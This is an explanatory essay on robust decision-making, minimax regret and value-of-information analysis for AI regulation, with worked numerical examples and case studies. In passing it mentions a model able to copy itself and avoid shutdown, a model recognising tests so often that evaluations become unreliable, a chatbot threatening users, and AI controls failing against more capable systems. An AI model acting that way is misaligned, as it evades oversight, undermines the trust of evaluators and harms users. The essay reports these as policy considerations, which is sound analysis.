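Suppose three experts advise the minister and put the baseline risk p at 2%, 7% and 20%. (All numbers here are illustrative.) The expert at 2% would do nothing, the one at 7% would adopt the reporting rule, and the one at 20% would adopt the testing rule. They have heard one another's arguments, and none has changed their estimate. If the minister averaged the estimates, she would get 9.7%, just above the 9% switching point between reporting and testing, so she would choose testing. But if the expert at 20% had not been consulted, the average would have been 4.5% and she would have chosen reporting. Averaging gives each expert equal weight, which she has no particular reason to do.

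Analysts use the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the model or the values to use. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making for such cases. The goal is to find a *robust policy*, which does acceptably well across many plausible views, though it may not be the best under any of them.

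### Running the analysis backwards

The usual approach is to agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call this "predict-then-act". They think it works well when the forecasts are accurate and uncontroversial. Otherwise people argue about the forecast instead of the policy, or they commit to a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that relying on predictions can undermine trust in experts.

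Robust Decision Making starts from the plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail:

1. The people taking the decision write down their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each option through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time. Each set of assumptions is one "future".
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures where an option succeeds from those where it fails. This step is called *scenario discovery*.
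4. They compare the options, often by *regret*, which is how much worse an option does than the best one available in the same future.
5. They use the failures to design a better option, and start again.

RAND did this for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan, which did not consider climate change, was to meet growing demand by using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. RAND tested the plan against 200 possible futures. In 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate, which the agency counted as failure.

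Scenario discovery then showed that only three of the six uncertain inputs mattered, and only in combination, so disagreement about the other three could not have changed the verdict. The plan failed when rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

RAND next tried keeping the same early actions but having the agency compare projected supply and demand every five years and respond if the gap grew too large. This cut the failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, which cut them to 25. Adding every enhancement would have removed nearly all the failures but been harder to carry out. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan won support even from people who doubted climate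 change, though this is RAND's account of its own method.

### How scenario discovery exposes decisive disputes

The previous sections changed one or two disputed numbers at a time. Scenario discovery serves the same purpose when there are too many disputed numbers to check by hand.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress guaranteed to compensate them for losses from very large attacks. In 2007, Congress debated whether renewing the guarantee would save or cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 inputs over thousands of runs, and two of them best distinguished the runs in which the guarantee saved money from those in which it didn't. One was the chance of an attack causing more than $40bn of losses, about twice those of 2001. The other was how much a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners.

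Before Congress renewed the guarantee, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury concluded that it would be costly, assuming that Congress would otherwise pay uninsured owners nothing. Almost any other assumption reversed that conclusion. The decisive dispute was therefore partly about how politicians behave after a disaster, and studying only terrorists would not have revealed it.

A small version of the search for the testing rule uses 18 futures, which combine three values of p (2%, 7% and 20%), three shares of the risk that testing removes (10%, 25% and 40%) and two costs for the rule ($18bn and $22bn). Each cell of the table gives the rule's gain over doing nothing, in billions of dollars, first at the higher cost and then at the lower.

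| Baseline risk (p) | Testing removes 10% | Testing removes 25% | Testing removes 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −20 to −16 | −17 to −13 | −14 to −10 |
| 7% | −15 to −11 | −4.5 to −0.5 | +6 to +10 |
| 20% | −2 to +2 | +28 to +32 | +58 to +62 |

The rule loses money in 11 of the 18 futures. If p is 2%, it loses money whatever the other numbers are. If p is 7%, the result depends on how well testing works. The dispute over cost changes the result only when p is 20% and testing removes 10% of the risk. An official should therefore ask about p first and effectiveness second, and she can ignore the dispute over cost.

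Scenario discovery would also suit Jones's simulation of spending on AI safety. It would identify what the draws in which spending nothing was best had in common.

### The regret table

The same method applies to the minister's three experts, with each expert's estimate of p as one "future". The gains and regrets are in billions of dollars.

| Option | Gain at 2% | Gain at 7% | Gain at 20% | Regret at 2% | Regret at 7% | Regret at 20% | Worst regret |
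|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 30 | 30 |
| Reporting | −1 | +1.5 | +8 | 1 | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Testing | −15 | −2.5 | +30 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 15 |

If the expert who estimates 20% is right, testing is the best option and gains $30bn. Reporting gains $8bn, so its regret is $22bn.

The minister could choose the option whose worst regret is smallest, a rule called *minimax regret*. That option is testing, with a worst regret of $15bn, although two of the three experts think it loses money. She would choose it because the most she can lose by testing needlessly is less than the most she can lose by failing to test.

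### Adding a staged option

The last step of Robust Decision Making is to look for better options than those already listed. Testing does badly at 2% and reporting does badly at 20%, so a plan with a trigger is worth adding to the comparison. Under this plan, the government adopts the reporting rule now and makes testing compulsory if a named warning sign appears, such as an outside evaluator finding a model that can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

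Suppose this *staged option* gains −$2bn at 2%, +$1bn at 7% and +$24bn at 20%. It does slightly worse than plain reporting at 2% and 7% because the government has to keep testers ready, and $6bn worse than immediate testing at 20% because the tests start late. Its regrets are $2bn, $0.5bn and $6bn, so its worst regret is $6bn, well below the $15bn for immediate testing. Each of the three experts prefers another option, but none thinks this one is a bad mistake.

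Disagreement about whether the warning would come in time could now change the decision. The staged option has the smallest worst regret as long as it gains more than $15bn in the 20% view. If the sign appeared too late to help, the staged option would gain no more than the $8bn that plain reporting gains in that view, and immediate testing would again have the smallest worst regret. The minister therefore needs to ask the experts how likely the sign is to appear early enough, which is a narrower question than the size of p.

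A vague warning sign would also cause trouble. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies have published very different thresholds for action, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people stopped contributing to a common defence once they were unsure where the danger threshold lay. A law that names the test, the tester and the score would leave less room to dispute whether a model has crossed the threshold.

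### Which views count as plausible

The regret table has a serious weakness, because its results can depend heavily on the most worried expert's estimate. If that expert's probability were 10% instead of 20%, then among the original three options, reporting would gain $3bn and testing $5bn. The worst regrets would become $5bn for doing nothing, $2bn for reporting and $15bn for testing, so reporting would have the smallest worst regret by a wide margin.

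Minimax regret favours testing if the highest estimate is above 16.5% and reporting if it is below. The lowest estimate matters much less. If the expert at 2% said 0% instead, testing's worst regret would rise to $20bn, still below reporting's $22bn. The expert at 7% has no influence, because none of the worst regrets comes from that estimate, and consulting more experts who said 7% would not change the minister's choice.

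So the choice depends on whether any expert estimate above 16.5% counts as plausible, and a dispute about that is itself decisive. People can also manipulate the result. Someone who wants testing needs to find only one respectable expert who estimates 20%, and someone who wants reporting needs only to get that expert dismissed as a crank.

The choice of scenarios can also introduce bias. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of the 15 scenarios behind the US government's list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, which tilted the list towards terrorism. They propose declaring in advance the features on which scenarios can differ, such as whether the harm is intended, and then including one scenario for every combination. This lets critics see where the bias came in, though it doesn't remove it. The minister could similarly decide who counts as an expert before hearing any estimates.

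*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with *maximin*, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With experts at 2%, 7% and 10%, every option does worst at 10%. At that probability, the expected damage plus the cost of the rule comes to $100bn if the government does nothing, $97bn with reporting and $95bn with testing. Maximin picks testing because it costs $2bn less than reporting at 10%, even though it would cost $14bn more if p were 2%. Minimax regret takes both differences into account and picks reporting.

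### What Mogensen and Thorstad found

Philosophers paid little attention to Robust Decision Making until Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) asked in *Tough enough?* whether its advice is rational. (Thorstad also made the argument about extinction risk in the previous section.) *Tough enough?* discusses four problems that bear on the minister's choice.

The method may rely on the probabilities it is meant to avoid. Analysts often prefer the plan that succeeds in more futures, but a count such as "120 of 200" is informative only if the 200 are a fair sample, and counting every future equally is very similar to giving each the same probability. The same problem arises if the minister counts experts. Giving each an equal chance of being right implies an overall p of 9.7%, which is the average she started with. One possible reply is that the experts' estimates are not rival guesses at a single correct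 number, so the weights on them are not probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, partly because the method's advocates call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply fails completely for futures such as levels of rainfall, because exactly one of them will happen.

Minimax regret avoids counting experts, but its result depends only on the most extreme estimates, which is why the expert who estimated 7% had no influence. Mogensen and Thorstad make the same objection to related rules that use only the highest and lowest estimates.

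Regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose someone proposes repealing the existing safety rules, which would save $18bn and raise the risk by two-fifths. Repeal would gain $10bn at 2%, but lose $10bn at 7% and $62bn at 20%, so its worst regret would be too large for it to be chosen. But it would be the best option at 2%, which raises testing's regret there from $15bn to $25bn. Reporting's worst regret is still $22bn, so adding repeal to the list makes reporting beat testing, even though no one has changed an estimate.

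Mogensen and Thorstad's solution comes from voting theory. Suppose 60% of voters prefer a climate policy that combines taxes with subsidies and 40% prefer taxes alone. If two versions of the combined policy split its supporters evenly, taxes alone win with 40% of the vote against 30% for each version. *Approval voting*, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this. Similarly, an analyst could count the views under which each option meets a fixed standard, instead of comparing it with the best option available. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed standard especially suits catastrophes, since a catastrophe is just as bad when nobody could have prevented it.

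Suppose the government caps the expected damage plus the cost of the rule at $180bn. At 20%, doing nothing ($200bn) and reporting ($192bn) both fail. Testing ($170bn) and the staged option ($176bn) pass in all three views. Adding the repeal proposal doesn't change which of these options pass. But with a limit of $100bn, every option would fail at 20% and pass in the other two views, so the standard wouldn't help the minister choose. Part of the dispute over which experts to count therefore shifts to where to set the limit.

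The last problem is that the method was too new in 2020 to have a track record on decisions that play out over decades. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore judge it by whether its principles are sound. They reach no firm verdict but conclude that the principle behind it deserves further work.

### Are the probabilities any use at all?

Someone who thinks the experts' numbers are baseless will object to putting them in a table. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there are three ways to justify a probability and that all of them fail for human extinction by AI. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but there are no past extinctions of this kind to count. The second is to calculate from a theory, as astronomers do when they use physics and the record of smaller asteroid strikes to estimate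 the chance of a catastrophic one, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

A government also cannot tell which forecasters to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to be confident which was better, so a forecaster who said 1% when the true probability was one in a million would in practice go undetected.

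They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that Narayanan and Kapoor also make estimates, but in words. "Negligible" is an estimate, and their claim that restricting development would probably increase the risk raises the question of how much. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus but was writing in a personal capacity, also cited its forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, two weeks before the invasion. This doesn't really answer the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can build a record on geopolitical events. But both sides support forecasting AI milestones, and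 policymakers would need such forecasts to choose the warning sign for a staged option.

A reader of their essay made the stronger objection that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, so a government should also check that its policies would help if the risk were high. Requiring an option to be "helpful even if the risk is negligible" tests it only against the lowest estimate of the risk. If p were zero, the reporting rule would lose $2bn, so it would pass only if the reports were worth more than that for some other purpose, such as catching fraud. It could pass and still have a regret of $22bn if p were 20%.

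Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. On that principle, the minister should ignore an estimate of 20% until somebody justifies it, whereas under minimax regret she would include it until somebody gave her a reason to exclude it. The argument that nobody can know the risk doesn't settle this, because it counts as much against ruling out 20% as against believing it. The minister has to decide who has the burden of proof, which is a question about values rather than about AI.

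### Uses in AI policy

Nobody appears to have published a full Robust Decision Making analysis of an AI policy, which would run a model through many futures, calculate the regret of each option, and search for the conditions under which it fails. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) does the regret calculation for climate policy. It finds the best policy for each possible state of the world, calculates how much worse that policy would do in the other states than the best policy for each, and chooses the one with the smallest worst regret. This was possible because climate economics has established models. In AI, the closest equivalents are studies like *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, whose ten cases all come from one model.

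Mengesha and colleagues come nearest to applying the method, though they use ratings instead of a simulation. They think governments prepare too narrowly. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain didn't plan for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues therefore listed 65 capabilities a government might need in an AI crisis and asked how useful each would be in a wide range of scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks.

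They then ranked the capabilities under several decision rules, such as "useful without backfiring" or "essential in the worst cases". Most rules gave nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries at the top. If that holds up, a government could start building those capabilities before settling how much risk it is willing to take. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing an AI system already in use came top with 32%. So a dispute over which rule to use could still change the decision.

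The result is preliminary. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, and its members did the ratings themselves, scoring each of the 13 at most twice. They say they consider the ranking tentative.

Mengesha borrows the idea without the calculations. The proposal is a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would record in advance what they would do in a set of scenarios, so that gaps and conflicts in their plans show up before a crisis. In 2026, one advocate of the method proposed building shared software to generate tens of thousands of AI futures, so that policy organisations could test their plans against them. The advocate knew of nobody doing this.

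RAND has run discussion exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Rich Girven counts 52 sessions with policymakers, researchers and people from industry. In one exercise, participants disagreed about whether AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever built it first, and those who thought it would wanted a more aggressive American response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). In another, participants' priorities included having a detailed response plan before the crisis began (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*).

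Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make the fullest case for a policy that would work in many futures. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and build the ability to regulate well later. Their measures include reporting requirements, audits, whistleblower protections and rules that take effect only if a specified event occurs. They think governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on this, because AI is so important that even a 5% chance of helping would repay the cost many times over. If AI progress stalled, the measures would be mostly redundant, and the main loss would be the money spent.

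In the regret table's terms, this is a staged option. Winter and Bullock assert that its regret is low but do not calculate it. Their argument depends on two claims that critics could dispute. The first is that the measures barely slow innovation. Winter and Bullock describe an abandoned federal reporting rule as asking roughly five companies to send one email every few months, but audits would cost more. The second is that the government would have time to act once the danger was clear. They accept that preparation would no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious risks were appearing. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) also recommends controls that depend on conditions instead of a single forecast to 2030, but does not quantify them either.

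### Measures that opposed camps both support

Without a model, officials can still look for measures that people want for opposite reasons. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) describe what the two camps agree on, even though the camps expect very different futures. The statement came out of a two-day workshop where some of the co-authors tried to find strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised when they couldn't.

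Besides safety disclosures and independent audits, both camps want:

- stronger protection for whistleblowers, and legal protection for independent safety researchers
- more technical expertise inside government
- a bar on current AI systems controlling critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres
- ways of controlling AI systems that would work even if the systems' goals turned out to be wrong
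- a watch for any company that uses AI to speed up its own research dramatically and in secret.

The measures attract support because they make sense on both forecasts, so agreeing on them doesn't require a compromise forecast. Such a compromise would probably satisfy neither camp, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a "middle ground" between the two outlooks is hard to find.

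But people can agree that a measure is helpful and still disagree about whether it is enough. The experts at 7% and 20% could both sign a statement in favour of the reporting rule, since both think it gains money. If the government stopped there and the expert at 20% was right, it would forgo $22bn. The same kind of disagreement lies behind the Asterisk statement. Kapoor and Narayanan think that other controls will help to manage AI even if nobody works out how to give it the right goals. AI 2027 agrees about weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes far more capable than people, which would make the shared list only a start.

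## Ranking the remaining disputes by the value of settling them

Several disputes could still change the minister's choice between doing nothing, reporting and testing. Her experts put the baseline risk p at 2%, 7% and 20%, and they also disagree about how well testing works and what it would cost. She can pay for research on only some of these disputes before she decides. Decision analysts would rank them by their *value of information*, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. This value is zero if no answer would change her choice.

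The regret table let her compare options without deciding how likely each expert was to be right. To calculate the value of information, she needs to give each view a weight. She can start with equal weights, which are illustrative, like the other numbers.

### What full knowledge would be worth

With equal weights, p averages 9.67%. At that average, testing has an expected gain of $4.17bn and reporting $2.83bn, so the minister should choose testing if she has to decide today.

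Suppose she could find out which expert was right before choosing. At 2% she would do nothing and gain nothing, at 7% she would choose reporting and gain $1.5bn, and at 20% she would choose testing and gain $30bn. The three are equally likely, so she expects to gain $10.5bn. That is $6.33bn more than she expects if she chooses without knowing p, so she should pay no more than $6.33bn for any research on it.

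Decision analysts call this figure the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI):

EVPI = average gain if she chooses after learning the truth − gain from the option that is best on average

In symbols, a is an option, s is a possible state of the world, U(a, s) is the gain from a if s is true, and E is an average weighted by probability:

EVPI = Eₛ[maxₐ U(a, s)] − maxₐ Eₛ[U(a, s)]

The two terms differ only in the order of the steps. In the first she learns and then picks the best option, and in the second she picks a single option for all states before learning.

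### Settling one question at a time

Research usually answers only part of what a government would like to know. The value of settling one question compares the same two choices, but after the answer arrives she still has to average over everything she hasn't learned. If i is the part she learns and r is the rest, the value is

Eᵢ[maxₐ Eᵣ|ᵢ[U(a, i, r)]] − maxₐ Eₛ[U(a, s)]

Suppose she learns only whether p is 20%. If it is, she chooses testing and gains $30bn. If it isn't, the two remaining estimates average 4.5%, so she chooses reporting and gains $0.25bn. Her expected gain is $10.17bn, so this answer is worth $6.0bn. Then learning whether p is 2% or 7% adds only $0.33bn.

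She can value the other disputes the same way. Suppose testing is equally likely to remove 10%, 25% or 40% of the risk, and the rule is equally likely to cost $18bn or $22bn.

| What the minister learns before choosing | Value ($bn) |
|---|---|
| The exact value of p | 6.33 |
| Only whether p is 20% | 6.00 |
| How much of the risk testing removes | 4.39 |
| What the testing rule costs | 0.33 |
| Whether p is 2% or 7%, once she knows it isn't 20% | 0.33 |

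A minister with money for one study should use it to test whether the most worried expert is right. Settling the dispute between the other two experts could also change her choice, but it is worth about a twentieth as much.

The value of learning several answers usually isn't the sum of their separate values. Learning both p and the effectiveness of testing is worth $7.94bn, less than the $10.72bn total for learning each alone, because sometimes either answer would be enough to stop her from adopting a testing rule whose costs exceed its benefits.

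### What an imperfect study is worth

No study will tell the minister for certain whether p is 20%. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) allows for mistakes. If x is the study's result,

EVSI = Eₓ[maxₐ Eₛ|ₓ[U(a, s)]] − maxₐ Eₛ[U(a, s)]

For each result the study might produce, she updates her weights on the three views, picks the best option, and averages over the results.

Suppose a study reports "high" or "low" and is right 80% of the time. It has a 40% chance of reporting "high", after which she would give the 20% view a weight of two-thirds, choose testing and expect to gain $17.1bn. After a "low" result she would give that view a weight of one-ninth, choose reporting and expect to gain $1.1bn. Her overall expected gain is $7.5bn, which is $3.33bn more than she would expect without the study. The study is therefore worth a little over half as much as a perfect answer to the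 same question.

A study that is right 55% of the time is worth nothing. Even a "low" result would put her average estimate of p at 9%, where testing and reporting are equally good, so she could choose testing without the study and do just as well. The study would still score above zero by the measure used in the conditional trees project, because it would shift her beliefs a little.

### Why the whooping cranes abandoned their nests

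Wildlife managers have ranked real expert disagreements in this way. Runge, Converse and Lyons (2011), in *Which uncertainty?*, studied a flock of endangered whooping cranes that conservationists had been reintroducing to the eastern United States since 2001. The adults survived well, but by the spring of 2009 only three of the 41 nests in which they had laid eggs had hatched chicks, and only one chick had lived long enough to fly. The birds kept abandoning their nests, and nobody knew why.

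In March 2009 the manager of the Necedah National Wildlife Refuge in Wisconsin met crane experts for a four-day workshop. They proposed 34 explanations and kept the eight they found most credible. Each expert then divided 40 points among the eight according to the evidence. The group drew up seven strategies by asking what would help most if each explanation were true. Ten experts predicted how each strategy would affect the number of breeding pairs, the number of chicks raised, adult survival and the birds' condition before migration. Runge and colleagues averaged the predictions and combined the four measures into a score from 0 to 1, with about 60% of the weight on the number of chicks raised.

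Restoring meadows to provide more food had the best average score, 0.590. If the manager had known the right explanation before choosing, the expected score would have been 0.707, about 20% higher. The table lists five of the eight explanations.

| Explanation for the failed nests | Experts' weight | Best strategy if true | Its score | Score for restoring meadows | Share of the value of full knowledge |
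|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black flies harass nesting birds | 29.1% | Stop removing eggs from nests that look abandoned | 0.589 | 0.373 | 54% |
| Too little food on the refuge | 22.8% | Restore meadows | 0.992 | 0.992 | Under 1% |
| Captive rearing left birds poor parents | 11.9% | Keep people away from nests | 0.485 | 0.429 | 6% |
| People disturb the nests | 10.0% | Swap in eggs that are closer to hatching | 0.740 | 0.363 | 32% |
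| Biologists remove eggs too readily | 4.4% | Swap in eggs that are closer to hatching | 0.662 | 0.436 | 8% |

Each share comes from multiplying an explanation's weight by how much the best strategy under that explanation would improve on restoring meadows. The experts thought a food shortage was the second most likely explanation, but confirming it would have had almost no value, because the manager would restore meadows anyway. Confirming human disturbance would have been far more valuable, even though it had less than half the weight of a food shortage. So the disputes worth studying were those over black flies and human disturbance.

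The ranking depends on the accuracy of the experts' predictions. The experts predicted that if black flies were to blame, leaving the eggs alone would work better than killing the flies. Runge and colleagues suspected that the experts might have been tired or misunderstood the wording. If leaving the eggs alone had scored no better than killing flies (0.425), the value of testing the black fly explanation would have fallen by about three-quarters, and human disturbance would have ranked first.

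They also calculated how much the manager would learn by trying each strategy and watching the results. He would learn little from restoring meadows, the best strategy on average. He would learn the most from leaving the eggs alone, or from killing flies if he could measure the results very precisely. He might therefore have done better to try a less promising strategy for a few years and then switch.

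The analysis left out the cost and duration of the research. It also could not put a value on testing the 26 explanations the experts had dropped, or any that nobody had thought of. A high value of information doesn't mean that anyone can get the answer. According to *Prioritizing uncertainties to improve management of a reintroduction program* (2020), managers and scientists were still substantially uncertain about the cause in 2015, after several rounds of learning and changing their methods.

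### Answers that come too late

Time is the scarcer resource in AI policy. Both international assessments describe an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more emphasis on the risk of waiting. It warns that evidence lags behind the technology, so by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to use it.

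To decide whether to wait for a study, the government can compare the value of the information with what it would lose through the delay. Suppose the 80% accurate study would take half the period the rule is meant to cover, and that the costs and benefits of either rule build up evenly over that period. A minister who does nothing until the result arrives can expect half of $7.5bn, or $3.75bn. That is less than the $4.17bn she can expect from adopting testing now without ever commissioning the study.

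She could also adopt the testing rule now, run the study, and change course if the result is "low". Her expected gain would then be half of $4.17bn plus half of $7.5bn, or $5.83bn. This assumes she can repeal the rule and stop paying for it. If most of the $20bn goes on setting up an inspectorate, she would do better to start with reporting, which is cheaper to abandon.

*Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* (Shea, Tildesley and colleagues, 2014) measured how quickly an answer loses its value in an epidemic. Britain lost about 7 million animals to disease control in its 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak, while scientists argued over competing models. The study compared four culling policies under three assumptions about how far the virus spreads between farms. If the three were weighted equally, knowing the correct assumption before an outbreak would cut the expected cost of lost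 livestock by £61.2m, or 11%, while learning it a month in would save only £20.1m. If officials put half the weight on the pattern seen in 2001, knowing the correct assumption would be worth £45.9m beforehand and less than £1m a month in.

The chance to learn also changed the best initial policy. With equal weights and no chance to revise the policy later, it was best to cull animals on infected farms, farms with dangerous contacts and all neighbouring farms. If officials could revise the policy after a month, it was better to spare the neighbouring farms at first.

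### Research questions about AI

A government can use the same reasoning to decide which AI research to fund. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, covers technical research but not policy research. Its priorities on biological weapons include practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and "uplift studies", which measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could do. The thresholds matter because an uplift study can help a government choose only if the government knows how much uplift would change its policy.

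The laboratory trial run by Active Site, whose results the forecasters in an earlier section tried to predict, is a good test case. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. So few novices finished the core tasks, with or without language models, that the trial could not detect a modest effect on completion. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

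The value of that result depends on the switching point. A government that would require a costly safeguard only if models tripled novices' success could stop worrying about those particular models. A government that would act on a 1.5-fold increase would learn little, because the range extends well above and below 1.5. The result also went out of date quickly, because developers had released stronger models by the time it appeared in February 2026.

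Another 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports a very different result. Novices working on computer-based problems were right about 5% of the time without models and more than 17% of the time with them. Both studies' results can be true. The remaining dispute is whether planning or hands-on skill is the main obstacle for a would-be attacker, and a government that thinks it is hands-on skill would gain little from another computer-based trial.

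Some questions become harder to answer the longer a government waits. METR (2026) tried to repeat an experiment on how much AI tools speed up experienced programmers, which bears on how fast AI could accelerate AI research. In early 2025, programmers had taken 19% longer when they could use AI. In the second experiment, which began that August, many programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. The raw data suggested that the original participants now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger and calls its own data very weak evidence. A government that expects to need such a measurement should pay for it while people are still willing to work without AI.

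Research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is valuable for a different reason. Better methods could improve many tests at once, and a government that adopts the testing rule would also get a more effective rule. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers, found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the test results could not provide reliable evidence about the model's real aims. A test that a dangerous model and a safe model would both pass is as uninformative for the decision as the study that is right 55% of the time. In the running example, raising that study's accuracy to 80% increases its value from nothing to $3.33bn.

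More research is less useful where governments already know what works. The contributors in Singapore judged the science on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse to be comparatively mature, and thought the main obstacles were getting companies to adopt common standards and making safeguards hard to remove. A minister deciding whether to require those standards probably doesn't need another study first.

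### Whose weights?

The most common objection is that the calculation still requires the probabilities that experts couldn't agree on. The minister's $6.33bn depends on the equal weights, and the experts can't supply better ones. Experts who are certain of their own estimates will say that more research on p is worth nothing, although their disagreement is why she wants it.

She can repeat the calculation with different weights. In the table, the two lower estimates share equally whatever weight the 20% view doesn't have.

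| Weight on the 20% view | Best option without research | Value of full knowledge ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Reporting | 1.6 |
| 10% | Reporting | 2.7 |
| 29% | Reporting, narrowly | 6.7 |
| 50% | Testing | 4.8 |
| 80% | Testing | 1.9 |

Research is worth most when the weights she gives the different views leave her almost indifferent between two options, and less when she is nearly sure of any one view. But finding out whether 2% or 7% is right never adds more than $0.5bn, whatever weight she gives the 20% view. If her colleagues each did the calculation with their own weights, most would rank the same question first, so they could commission the study without agreeing on the weights.

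Health economists often check their results in this way. *Value of information analysis for pandemic response*, which examines the supply of intensive-care beds at the start of COVID-19, calculates the value of information separately for planners with no prior knowledge and for those who expected a severe outbreak. For planners with no prior knowledge, full information was worth between zero and 65 beds, depending on how much harm they thought it did to take beds from other patients. *Health and economic burden of respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) disease*, which compares ways to protect young children in 72 countries, has a more reassuring result. The value of research varied with the amount a government would pay for better health, and peaked where the preferred option changed. Yet in every country, and at most of those amounts, the question most worth studying was how likely infected children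 of each age were to need hospital treatment.

### When learning does harm

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower what a rational person expects to gain from a decision. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions under which this holds. One is that the person's actions don't change the probabilities of the states they are uncertain about. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that people can end up worse off when others react to the information.

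This could easily happen with AI. Suppose the minister publishes a study showing that p is 2%, and developers respond by dropping their voluntary tests, which raises p to 5%. The expected damage rises by $30bn, and the reporting rule would recover only $0.5bn of that. She had a one-in-three chance of getting this result, so the reaction costs her an expected $9.8bn, more than the $6.33bn the knowledge was worth. She could keep the result confidential, or make the voluntary tests compulsory before she commissions the study. A detailed uplift study could also cause harm more directly, by showing attackers which steps a model helps with most.

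### Research as an excuse for delay

An industry that opposes a rule can always ask for more research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares recent calls for stronger evidence on AI with the campaigns against rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". Similar wording doesn't prove similar motives, and Casper and colleagues accept that people who want evidence-based AI policy hold a wide range of views.

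Casper and colleagues' stronger argument is that a government without rules may never get the evidence, because companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to begin with rules that produce information, and propose 15 objectives for them. In the running example, the reporting rule is both an option and a source of evidence, so it is worth more than its $2.83bn expected gain if the reports would help the minister decide later whether to require testing. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the European Union and the United States have begun introducing measures of this kind, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

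Waiting is still sometimes right. *Control fast or control smart* describes research on outbreaks in which very early control measures may do worse than later ones, because officials don't yet know how the disease will spread. Waiting is also worth more when an action can't be undone, such as releasing a model's parameters for anyone to download. The minister can test a request for delay by asking which question the research will answer, which result would change her choice, when that result will arrive and what rule will apply until then.

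### Values that change

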